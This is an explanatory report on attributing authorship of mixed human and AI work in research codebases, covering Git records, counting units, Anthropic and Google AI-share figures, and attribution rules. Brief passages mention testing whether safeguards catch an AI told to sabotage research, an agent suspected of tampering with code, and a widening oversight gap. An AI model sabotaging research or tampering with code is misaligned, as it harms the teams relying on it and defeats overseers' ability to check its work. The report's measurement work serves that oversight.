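# Attributing Authorship of Mixed Human and AI Work in Research Codebases

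## How humans and AI share the work in a research codebase

The research codebases in this report are the shared programs, settings and records that teams use to build and test AI models. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of this material by hand, but AI tools now draft a large part of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May.

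Attributing authorship means working out how much of a research codebase to credit to people and how much to AI. This is difficult because most pieces of the work don't have a single author. A person describes what they want, an AI tool drafts it, and the person corrects the draft or discards it and asks again.

### From an idea to the shared codebase

Software teams keep their code under version control, which records each saved version of the files, who saved it, and when. Git is the most common version control system, and GitHub is a website that hosts Git codebases and adds tools for discussing changes.

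Suppose a researcher keeps losing work when training runs crash, and wants the runs to save their progress more often. The researcher opens a coding agent (an AI system that takes an instruction, then edits files, runs code and makes commits by itself) and types two sentences about the problem. The agent reads some files, writes 200 lines and runs the tests. The researcher reviews the result, deletes 60 lines that handle a case that will never occur, and writes 20 new ones. The file now has 160 new lines, and the agent wrote 140 of them.

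Much of this history is already missing from the file. The idea was in the researcher's head, the instruction is in the agent's session log, and the 60 deleted lines are gone. Losses on this scale are common. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers and found that only 59% of the code the agents produced survived into commits. People chose not to keep most of the rest. Ordinary codebases don't link sessions to commits, and the team could see these losses only because the developers had installed a logging tool that does so line by line.

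The next step is the commit, a saved set of changes. Git stores each commit with an identifier, the author's name and email address, the date, a message and the lines that changed. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. Git normally fills in both names from the settings on the machine, so an agent working on the researcher's laptop will usually commit under the researcher's name. Some tools add a co-author tag, a line at the end of the message that names the AI as a contributor. *Agent or Human?* (2026) concludes that if nobody discloses the agent's part, later detection cannot settle which commits it wrote.

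The researcher then opens a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared codebase. A colleague reads it and asks for changes. An AI may do some of the review too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. A reviewer who spots a serious error may shape the final code without writing any of it. The review comments stay on the pull request's page, outside the Git history.

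The last step is the merge, which makes the proposed change part of the shared codebase. How much history survives depends on a setting. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three methods:

- A merge commit preserves every commit in the pull request and adds a marker where they joined.
- A squash merge combines them all into one new commit.
- A rebase merge adds the commits one by one, but gives them new identifiers and updates the committer information.

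Many teams like squash merging because it keeps the history short. If our researcher had saved the agent's 140 lines in one commit and the 20 handwritten lines in another, a squash would combine them into a single commit of 160 lines. GitHub warns that this loses the record of "who authored the squashed commits". GitHub drafts a message for the combined commit, and the codebase's settings determine what the draft includes. The person merging can then edit it, so a co-author tag may be lost.

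### The main forms of mixed work

The agent in this example is one of several ways in which AI text gets into a codebase, and they leave very different traces.

With autocomplete, the editor shows a suggested line or function in grey, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. The programmer makes a small decision like this every few seconds. Once accepted, the suggestion looks like typed text, and only the tool's telemetry (its records of how it was used) shows where it came from. The programmer may still rewrite the line a minute later.

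Text pasted from a chat leaves less evidence of its origin. Anthropic's staff worked this way from about 2023, generating short snippets with a chatbot and copying them into their editors. In the editor, such a paste looks the same as one from a website or another file. The conversation, if anyone kept it, is stored in a separate system.

In a supervised agent session, the person stays nearby while the agent works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds from when Claude started working until it stopped. Users must approve each action by default, but they can switch approval off. New users automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often,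 in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so a session without manual approvals is poor evidence that nobody was watching.

In other cases, a person only starts and approves a long run. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the 99.9th percentile) went from under 25 minutes to over 45. Usage has since grown a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and that more researchers were running four or more agents at once. People still intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the agents completed successfully.

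How common is each mixture? Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by who wrote the lines that reached a commit:

| Who wrote the committed lines | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Person wrote all of them | 25% |
| Person and agent both wrote some | 34% |
| Agent wrote more than 99% | 41% |

Agents wrote 55% of committed lines on average, but few sessions were close to that average. In most, either the agent or the person wrote nearly all the lines. The share of sessions in which the agent did so grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The data come from early adopters who agreed to public logging, so these proportions may not hold at an AI company. In sessions where people wrote every line, they still used the agent to explain existing code, look for bugs or handle Git, and this is probably true at an AI company too.

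### The work that never reaches a merge

Everything so far concerns code that somebody wanted to keep. A research codebase also holds, or sits beside, experiment configurations (files that set values such as model size, training data and learning rate), scripts that analyse one batch of results, and the results themselves. A researcher may try thirty configurations and keep one. The other twenty-nine also took real work, and the team may have learned more from them than from the one it kept. They often stay in a personal branch or on a computing cluster until someone deletes them. Anthropic's production figure covers merged lines, while the company's leaders have given a separate estimate of 90% or more that includes scripts and experimental code.

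Some of the work produces no code. OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the text its agents produced for researchers. The scheme divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August it had grown, as had technical help and run monitoring. An agent can spend hours watching a training run or finding out why a job failed without adding a line to the codebase, so a count of merged code will miss this work.

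The same count also misses human work, especially the choice of which experiments are worth running. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output at OpenAI, which is consistent with the company's statement that people still set its research priorities. But I would not rely heavily on that fraction, because it measures volume of text, and a one-sentence decision can redirect a month of work.

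### Writing, deciding and speeding up

A reader may take "80% of our code" to mean who wrote the code, who decided what it should do, or how much faster the work went. Even for one small change, knowing one of these may not be enough to infer the others.

The first is a question about text, and the AI-written share answers it: the part of a stated body of work credited to AI, divided by the whole of that body. For the researcher's change, counting lines, that is

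$$\text{AI-written share} = \frac{140}{160} = 87.5\%.$$

The result depends on the attribution rule, the stated test for whether mixed work is credited to a human, to AI or to both. AI's share here would be 0% if the rule credited whole commits to the named author, and 100% if it credited AI with any commit an agent touched.

Who made the decisions is a separate question. The researcher picked the problem and rejected part of the solution, while the agent chose how to write the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried to measure this division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning (what to do, what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions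 and 20% of the execution decisions. The study left out non-interactive runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People presumably steer those less, so the human share of decisions across all use is probably lower.

An autonomy figure measures how much work AI did without detailed human direction, as distinct from how much it wrote. AI can write a high share of the work with low autonomy. In the SWE-chat sessions where agents wrote virtually everything, the most common type of user was still the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to a fixed goal and corrects the agent's output meticulously. An agent that takes more actions per prompt does not always have more autonomy, either. In Anthropic's data, an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five, perhaps because a precise instruction gives the agent more to do.

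Speed is further still from the share of lines. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's week and an agent makes that part eight times as fast. If nothing else changes, the same week's work now takes

$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{8} = 0.65$$

of the time it did, a speed-up of about 1.5. This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic itself invokes: the parts that have not sped up cap the overall pace. The company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and it calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code was also work nobody would otherwise have done, such as more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April for one class of errors. Such work may be valuable, but it raises the line count without making the projects already under way any quicker.

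Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the company's AI research as significantly faster thanks to AI but not yet twice as fast. The two estimates do not strictly conflict, since Kwa's concerns a researcher's output and Anthropic's concerns the pace of research as a whole, which also depends on things like computing power. I think Kwa's estimate depends mostly on the condition about line quality, and Anthropic's remark about overstatement counts against that condition.

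### Who wants these numbers

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, make the most developed case for collecting figures of this kind. They worry that handing AI research to AI could speed up AI progress unevenly, so that dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them. They also worry that it could widen the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Companies need data to tell whether human review is keeping pace with AI output, and governments need it to decide what companies must report or whether to require a minimum of human involvement. Outsiders currently have little evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes that evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases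 of information from companies".

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some come from experiments, such as testing whether a company's safeguards would catch an AI system told to sabotage research. Others come from staff surveys, including one on how far AI shapes high-stakes decisions like launching a training run. A third group tracks daily operations, such as how researchers divide their time. The last group covers the organisation's headcount, computing power, spending, and list of actions AI systems may take without approval.

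The 14 metrics do not include the AI-written share of code, but one of them tracks how often AI-generated outputs turn out to have defects and how closely anyone had checked them. To compute it, a company must first know which outputs are AI-generated. The paper acknowledges that in practice these outputs will be partly human-written, and that companies may therefore have to build systems to track which portions came from AI.

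No single metric is enough, on this account, because each can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Computing costs may take a growing share of research spending because AI is replacing labour, or because the company is training a bigger model. Headcount may stay the same while AI takes over nearly every task, if one remaining task still needs people. Written permissions may not match what teams allow in practice. Reading the metrics together can help correct for these problems. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-generated work are also rising. Comparing companies is harder, since they may use different methods to attribute work to AI, and a company that fears government intervention has a reason to understate its automation.

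*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the further problem of what value of any such metric would indicate too much risk. Chan and colleagues set no threshold. The later paper would instead tie the pace of development to evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building.

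## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

The AI-written share depends on the unit counted, such as lines or commits, and on the body of work used as the denominator. Even if a team knows exactly who wrote every line, these two choices can change the share by tens of percentage points. Anyone setting a threshold for the share, or comparing two companies' shares, needs to know which unit and denominator each figure uses.

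### A week with four AI shares

In a hypothetical week on a research team, coding agents write 6,000 lines that the team merges in 20 commits. People make 30 commits, which contain 2,000 lines they typed and 12,000 lines generated by a script that uses no AI. The script reads a description of a data format and prints the code for handling it. The agents also write 10,000 unmerged lines of small scripts that plot results or check a dataset.

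| What the team counts | From AI | Whole | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 6,000 | 20,000 | 30% |
| Merged lines, without generated code | 6,000 | 8,000 | 75% |
| Commits | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Written lines, with the unmerged scripts and without generated code | 16,000 | 18,000 | 89% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, and the team could publish any of these numbers under the heading "share of our code written by AI".

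Most of the gap between 30% and 75% comes from the 12,000 generated lines. They count as human work only because a person started the script, which may have taken a minute. If an agent had started it, a tool that credits the agent with everything it commits would have counted 18,000 of the 20,000 merged lines, or 90%, as AI work. Leaving generated code out gives 75% in both cases, which is a good reason to exclude it. This problem is especially likely in research codebases, where a ten-line loop can write a separate configuration file for each of several hundred experiments.

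### Units, from characters to tasks

Characters are the smallest unit in use. They suit autocomplete because the AI often finishes a line that a person began, and a line count would have to credit the whole line to one of them. Character counts give more credit to whoever writes long names and comments. Git normally shows changes line by line, so character counts usually have to come from the editor. The editor has no keystrokes to record when an agent writes a file directly.

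A line count is easy to get from Git, but it gives more credit to wordy code. If the agents in the invented week use three lines where a person would use two, their 6,000 lines are equivalent to 4,000 of a person's, and their share, excluding generated code, falls from 75% to 67%. A line count also gives little credit for diagnosis, since a day of it may lead to only one changed line.

Counting commits removes most of the advantage that line counts give to wordy or generated code, since 12,000 generated lines may arrive in a single commit, but it favors whoever commits most often. If the team tells its agents to commit after every step and they make 60 commits from the same 6,000 lines, the AI share of commits rises from 40% to 67%, though the code is identical. Squash merging lowers the share of anyone who works in small steps, because it combines their commits into one.

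A pull request is closer to a piece of work than a commit is, because it usually has a purpose that somebody could state in a sentence. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* calls pull requests an "incomplete measure" of how fast developers work but a close proxy for shipping features, and reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% as the company's staff adopted Claude Code. But one pull request can contain both an agent's draft and a person's corrections, so the rule for attributing mixed work affects a count of pull requests more than a count of lines.

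A count can also become misleading when the tools change. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic engineers as saying that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. In the meantime, the company moved to a new review system with its own "change requests", which had almost fully replaced pull requests by mid-July. A count of pull requests alone would have fallen sharply while the total number of merged changes was rising steeply.

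Tasks are closest to what most readers want to know about, but somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and whether fixing a typo counts as much as designing a training run. Task-based figures can also be far lower than code-based ones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company puts the share of this work led by Claude at about a quarter. Other measures track whether AI was used. Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported in a company survey that they used Claude in 60% of their work, but this figure doesn't show how much of that work Claude did.

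Hours are a further possibility, and they flatter AI. By August 2026, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the hours of interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. As a share of all hours, that is

$$\frac{6}{6+1} \approx 86\%.$$

But one employee can run several agents at once, and an hour of an agent's running time has no fixed relation to an hour of a person's time. Agent hours are more useful as a sign of strain on human attention. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

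### What goes below the division line

The broadest denominator is all the code that people and AI wrote, including drafts and scripts that ran only once. Using it raises the AI share, because agents produce code with little effort and people discard much of it. At an AI company, this denominator also has no clear boundary. Models write large amounts of code as exercises during their own training, and counting those exercises could bring the AI share close to 100% regardless of what the staff did.

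Merged code has a clear boundary, and somebody thought each piece of it worth keeping. It will usually give a lower AI share than all written code, as it does in the invented week, because agents now write so many of the scripts that are never merged.

Production code, the code that runs the company's products and main systems, is narrower still and can be the wrong denominator for a claim about research. A company might have agents write nearly all of its billing system while its researchers still write their training experiments by hand, or the reverse. The AI-written share of production code would not reflect a large change in how the research gets done.

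A team could also wait, and count only the code still present some months later. Suppose that after six months 3,000 of the agents' 6,000 merged lines remain, along with 1,600 of the 2,000 typed ones. The AI-written share of the surviving code is then

$$\frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000 + 1{,}600} \approx 65\%,$$

ten points lower than at the merge. This favours whoever writes code that lasts, which sounds like a measure of quality and only partly is one. Research code often disappears because the experiment gave its answer, and a bad function can survive for years because nobody dares to touch it. Credit also drifts over time. Git's usual line-by-line history shows who last changed a line, so an agent that reformats an old file can take over the credit for code a person wrote. And a figure that arrives six months late describes tools the team may no longer use.

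Each of these totals can cover either new code or the entire codebase, and the choice greatly changes the percentage. If the invented team's codebase held 180,000 lines before the week began, none of them from AI, then agents wrote 3% of it by the end of the week (6,000 of 200,000 lines). The team could then truthfully say both "AI writes 75% of our new code" and "AI wrote 3% of our codebase."

If a team has to give one number, merged lines excluding generated code is the easiest choice to defend. The team should also publish the counts behind it. From the four line counts (6,000, 2,000, 12,000 and 10,000) and the two commit totals, a reader can calculate every row of the table and choose the one that fits their question.

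### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is more than 80%, while its leaders' figure is 90% or more. The two have different denominators, because only the second includes scripts and experimental code. In the hypothetical week, including that code raised the share from 75% to 89%.

The scripts may not be the only cause, though. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative for two reasons. Its attribution pipeline has gaps, so some of Claude's lines go uncredited and the numerator is too small. The lines not credited to Claude also include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand, which makes the denominator too large.

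Anthropic gives no size for either correction, but modest ones would be enough to close the gap. Take 100 merged lines, with 80 credited to Claude. Suppose that Claude also wrote 5 of the other 20, which the pipeline missed, that a generator produced 6, and that people wrote the remaining 9. Among the lines that either a person or Claude wrote, Claude's share is

$$\frac{80 + 5}{100 - 6} = \frac{85}{94} \approx 90\%.$$

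So the two statements could agree on merged code alone, before anyone adds a single script.

Claude's actual share could be below 80%. The footnote covers only errors that make the share look too small, but other errors make it look too large. If Claude runs a code generator and commits the output, the pipeline may credit Claude with thousands of lines that a script produced. If a person rewrites half of a line that Claude drafted, the pipeline has to attribute the line to one of them. Anthropic does not explain how it handles either case.

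Anthropic has also used a much looser measure. Its announcement of contribution metrics puts the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across its teams. Assistance could include finding a bug that a person then fixed by hand. The range overlaps with the other two figures, but it measures something different, so putting them on the same chart would be misleading.

### Greenblatt's 50% and Amodei's 90%

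In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, in an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in an October 2025 analysis, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

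Greenblatt's estimate of AI's share of the code at Anthropic depends on which code is counted. AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If all useful code is counted, including scripts that ran only once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than 50%, though this is hard to measure. Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's logs and relied on public statements and private conversations with staff, so the 50% is an informed guess and deserves less weight than a measured figure.

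Amodei's own words support the part about teams. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and added that this was not uniform. A figure for teams can differ a great deal from a figure for the company. Imagine a company with two teams:

| | Merged lines | From AI | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
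| Large team | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% |
| Whole company | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50% |

Averaging the two teams' percentages gives 65%, because the small team gets as much weight as the large one. An executive who spends time with the most enthusiastic adopters may think the figure is closer to 90%. Many news articles reported the 90% without the qualification about teams. Greenblatt thinks this was reasonable, given how Amodei had put it.

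The most reusable part of the analysis is the definition Greenblatt wrote to judge the prediction. It covers code from the kind of work that employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant codebases. It leaves out code that models write during training, synthetic data, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. Work of a familiar kind counts even if no engineer would have had time for it, such as building a web page for browsing results. "All code written" has no clear boundary, so the definition limits it to work an employee might plausibly have done.

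Greenblatt acknowledges that under that last rule, the AI share can climb while the team's useful output hardly changes, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. A team could raise its AI share just by asking for more web pages.

Greenblatt's 50% and Anthropic's later 80% are compatible, since both concern merged lines and adoption grew quickly in the seven months between them. Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of Amodei's prediction to come true nine to fifteen months after he made it. At fourteen months, Anthropic's figure was a little over 80%, with the gaps described above. Greenblatt had also urged the company to publish a number and explain how it was measured and what it included. The May figure and its footnote partly meet that request.

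### "Code contributions" in the October 2026 filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, and it amended the filing a week later. According to the amended version, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The quoted passages do not define a contribution. It might be a line, a commit or a merged change, and the count might or might not include experimental code.

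In the next figure that Europa Press quotes, Anthropic measures the average daily volume of code "contributed" to its codebase per engineer. The company used the same word earlier in the year for a chart of merged lines per person. The most likely reading is therefore that the share also counts merged lines, in which case it rose from over 80% to over 90% between May and September. Anyone comparing the two figures should note that this reading is inferred from word choice.

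The volume figure allows a rough check on the share. Anthropic put the daily volume per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Call the 2024 average 1 unit. If contributions are lines, and if September's share held for the whole quarter, then a Claude share of exactly 90% would leave

$$45 \times 0.10 = 4.5$$

units a day that did not come from Claude. That is four and a half times everything an engineer contributed in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of it. It is hard to believe that engineers with agents at their disposal now type four times as much as they used to.

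Two explanations seem more likely. Claude's true share may be far above 90%. If people still typed as much as in 2024, their part would be 1 in 45, or about 2%. Alternatively, the remainder may be mostly generated code and lines by Claude that the pipeline missed, both of which the May footnote lists. "More than 90%" is consistent with both explanations. A reader who wants to know how much people still write needs a breakdown of the small remainder more than the headline share.

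Newspaper headlines again changed what the percentage was a share of. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) describes a share of the company's contributions as a share of "Claude's code", which suggests the model itself. According to the Europa Press headline, Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, which a reader could easily take to mean the entire codebase, although the filing's figure covers one month of new work.

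### Google's formula and its 75%

Google offers an example of a precise definition and a prominent figure that may have nothing to do with each other. In 2024 its engineers published a formula for the share of code that people wrote with the help of autocomplete:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{\text{accepted AI characters}}{\text{accepted AI characters} + \text{manually typed characters}}.$$

The formula counts text as it enters the editor, whether or not anyone merges it later. It excludes generated code, since nobody typed it and no AI suggested it. It also excludes text pasted from elsewhere, so the AI share can be too low when people paste from a chatbot. If the invented team treated its agents' lines as accepted suggestions and all lines were equally long, the formula would give 89%, the same as the row with the unmerged scripts.

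Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on 22 April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports both percentages without a formula, and it is unclear whether they were calculated with the formula from 2024.

There is some reason to doubt that Google used the same method for the 50% and the 75%. Google's engineers published the formula in June 2024 and reported a result of 50%. In October, Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. A share is unlikely to halve in four months while the tools improve, so Pichai was probably using a different measure by then. The 2024 formula also fits agents badly, because nobody accepts an agent's edits one suggestion at a time, so Google would have had to extend or replace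 it. If the method did change between the two figures, part of the rise could come from that change.

Surveys do not fill the gap, because they divide by the number of respondents rather than the amount of code. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, asked developers what share of the code they committed or contributed in 2025 was AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted, and the average answer was 42%. That average gives someone who committed 100 lines the same weight as someone who committed 10,000, and everyone in the sample already used AI at work. EconoTimes also cites a survey for the software company New Relic, in which 67% of 200 technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code output between 51% and 75%. The 67% is a share of managers, but readers could easily mistake it for a share of code.

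## Setting a rule for prompted, edited and selected work

An engineer on a research team asks a coding agent for a faster data loader, the part of a training program that reads examples from disk and passes them to the chips. The agent returns four versions of 200 lines each. The engineer picks the third, rewrites 30 of its lines and commits the result.

People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about how much of the loader AI wrote, because they may apply different attribution rules:

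| Attribution rule | Credit to AI for the loader |
|---|---|
| Any AI involvement counts | 100% |
| Whoever produced most of the surviving text gets all the credit | 100% |
| Surviving text, split in proportion | 85% (170 of 200 lines) |
| Whoever made the decisions | 0% if only the goal counts, 69% if all decisions count equally |
| What would have existed without the AI | Anything from 0% to 100% |
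| Who answers for the result | 0% |

### Counting any use of AI

The any-AI rule needs only a yes or no for each change, so a team can apply it even with poor records. It also suits readers whose main worry is missing something. For example, a security team that suspects an agent of tampering with code will want to see every change the agent touched, even if it wrote only three lines. Many open-source projects ask for this kind of disclosure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub codebases and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

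But if an engineer writes 2,000 lines by hand and asks an agent to correct the spelling in the comments, the any-AI rule credits AI with all 2,000. It would also credit AI with the quarter of SWE-chat sessions in which people wrote every committed line and used the agent for other things. Ye (2026) objects in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that asking "Did you use AI?" treats very different kinds of help as equivalent. A peer reviewer has to answer yes whether they had AI polish the wording of their own review or submitted a model's objections that they can't defend.

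With complete records, the any-AI share is an upper limit on how much work AI did autonomously. The limit stops being informative once everyone uses an agent every day, because the share will stay near 100% whether AI is fixing spelling or designing the training run. Records may also be incomplete. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness. A rule that depends on disclosure will undercount AI use wherever people lose credit for disclosing it.

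### Counting the text that survives

The text rule should give two people with the same records the same answer, since neither has to guess what anyone intended. The rule also fits the ordinary meaning of "AI-written" and helps the team find defects. If a model tends to make a certain mistake, the team needs to know which lines came from that model, whoever had the idea for them. Human review does not change where the lines came from, and *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) makes the same point about arguments in AI-assisted information theory proofs.

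Giving all the credit for a change to its larger contributor works poorly for totals. Suppose a team merges ten changes of equal size. The team would report an AI-written share of 100% if AI wrote 55% of each change, but 0% if AI wrote 45%. Splitting the credit in proportion would give 55% and 45%.

Even the proportional version needs a decision about edited lines. Suppose that 12 of the engineer's 30 rewritten lines differ from the agent's draft only in the name of a variable. If any changed line counts as human, AI's share of the loader is 85%. If a renamed line still counts as the agent's, the share is

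$$\frac{170 + 12}{200} = 91\%.$$

Either choice is reasonable, but switching between them will shift a team's AI share by six points with no change in the work.

The text rule fails when the hard part of the work leaves little text. For example, an agent might spend an hour in the logs of a failing training run before finding that the program divides by the batch size twice. If the researcher then types the corrected line, AI gets no credit under the rule, although the agent did nearly all of the work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error. A student dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model "merely as a typist", but the text rule would credit AI with the whole essay.

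A small human edit can also matter more than its length suggests. *From Formulation to Articulation* notes that a largely AI-generated proof may depend on one crucial human correction. If the engineer's 30 lines fixed a bug that paired images with the wrong labels, the loader would be useless without them. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, concludes from earlier work that people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone. The agent's share of the text therefore overstates its autonomy when people direct it closely and understates it when its main product is a diagnosis.

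### How much information is in a choice

The text rule also gives the engineer nothing for reading four versions and choosing one. Information theory offers a way to measure that choice. Picking one of $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so the engineer's choice carries

$$\log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, so choosing one of four equally likely versions carries two bits. When the options are not equally likely, choosing one that had probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If engineers accept the first version 70% of the time, accepting it carries about 0.5 bits, while choosing a version they pick 10% of the time carries about 3.3 bits.

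Choosing one of four versions supplies two bits of information, whether the engineer noticed that the other three silently skip some of the training data or all four are equally good. Tossing a coin twice would also supply two bits, so the count doesn't measure how valuable the choice was.

Measuring contributions in bits also makes selection look tiny next to typing. If each of the 30 rewritten lines carries about 10 bits, which is a guess, they total 300 bits. To contribute as much by selection alone, the engineer would have to choose among $2^{300}$ versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the two were added together, selection would therefore add almost nothing to the total. A team is better off recording how many versions the person saw and why they chose one, especially when the choice is between experiments rather than drafts of the same code.

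### A formula for the human share of the information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, apply information theory to the prompt. They ask how much easier the output is to predict once you know what the person typed. Let $x$ be the person's input and $y$ the output. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the less probable a text is, the more information it carries:

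$$I(y) = -\log p(y), \qquad I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

The first quantity is the information in the output when the model has seen no prompt. The second is the information that remains once the model has seen the prompt. The difference, $I(x;y) = I(y) - I(y \mid x)$, is the part that the prompt accounts for, and the human contribution is that part divided by the whole:

$$\phi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)} = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}.$$

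If an output carries 1,000 bits without the prompt and 850 with it, the human contribution is 15%.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had models polish the full text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. As expected, the measured human contribution fell as the models were given less human text. It also fell when the model wrote a longer text from the same title, or wrote more randomly. Telling the model to use rare words or mimic human writing, which might have inflated the score, made little difference. The measure still ranked the texts in the expected order when the researchers used one model's probabilities to score another model's output, which matters because many companies do not release their commercial models' probabilities.

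They also showed three annotators 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which example in each pair had the higher human contribution. The measure matched the majority's answer in 95.93% of pairs. This is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers only used pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the hardest cases. The instructions also defined human contribution as the share of the output's information that came from the human input, so the annotators were applying the paper's own definition. The result shows that the formula captures that definition well, but not that people would choose the definition themselves.

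Xie and colleagues tested only text and list computer code as future work. They warn against equating the measure with creativity, and note that a person's editing and selection may add a significant contribution. For the data loader, the basic formula would score the engineer's request against the agent's draft, leaving out the choice among four versions and the 30 rewritten lines.

Coding agents raise a further problem because they read existing files before they write. If those files count as part of $x$, the "human" input includes code that an earlier agent may have written. Pasted code is also a problem, since a person who copies a function from a website and asks the model to repeat it would score close to 100%.

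### Who made the decisions

A rule based on decisions comes closer than the others to what an autonomy figure should measure. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues distinguish expert nitpickers, who correct the agent's output in detail, from "vague requesters", who underspecify the task and leave the decisions to the agent. The agent may write almost all the code for both groups, so the text rule can't distinguish them as a decision rule can.

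Applying it to the loader requires a list of decisions. Suppose three were about planning: to make the loader faster, which four approaches to try, and which version to keep. The engineer made the first and last, and the agent made the second. Suppose another ten were about execution, such as how many files to read at once and how much data to hold in memory, and the agent made eight of them. AI then made 33% of the planning decisions, 80% of the execution decisions and 69% of all 13, but its share is 0% if only the decision to make the loader faster counts.

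Anthropic counted decisions in this way in the Claude Code study described earlier, which covered about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These shares varied with how much Claude did on its own. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

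That pattern suggests the shares measure something real, but they depend on a model judge (an AI model that rates or classifies work), and there is no good way to check it. Anthropic says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. It compared its classifiers with a strong reference model and found agreement on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistakes. A share of decisions also counts naming a function as much as choosing between two training methods. And the study cannot show what happened afterwards, including whether anyone kept the code.

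Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They analysed 638 chat logs about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. A model judge broke each conversation into goals and specific requirements, then traced who had introduced each requirement or prompted the other party to introduce it. Users did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task, and models did 96–99% of the execution. The models' share of goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

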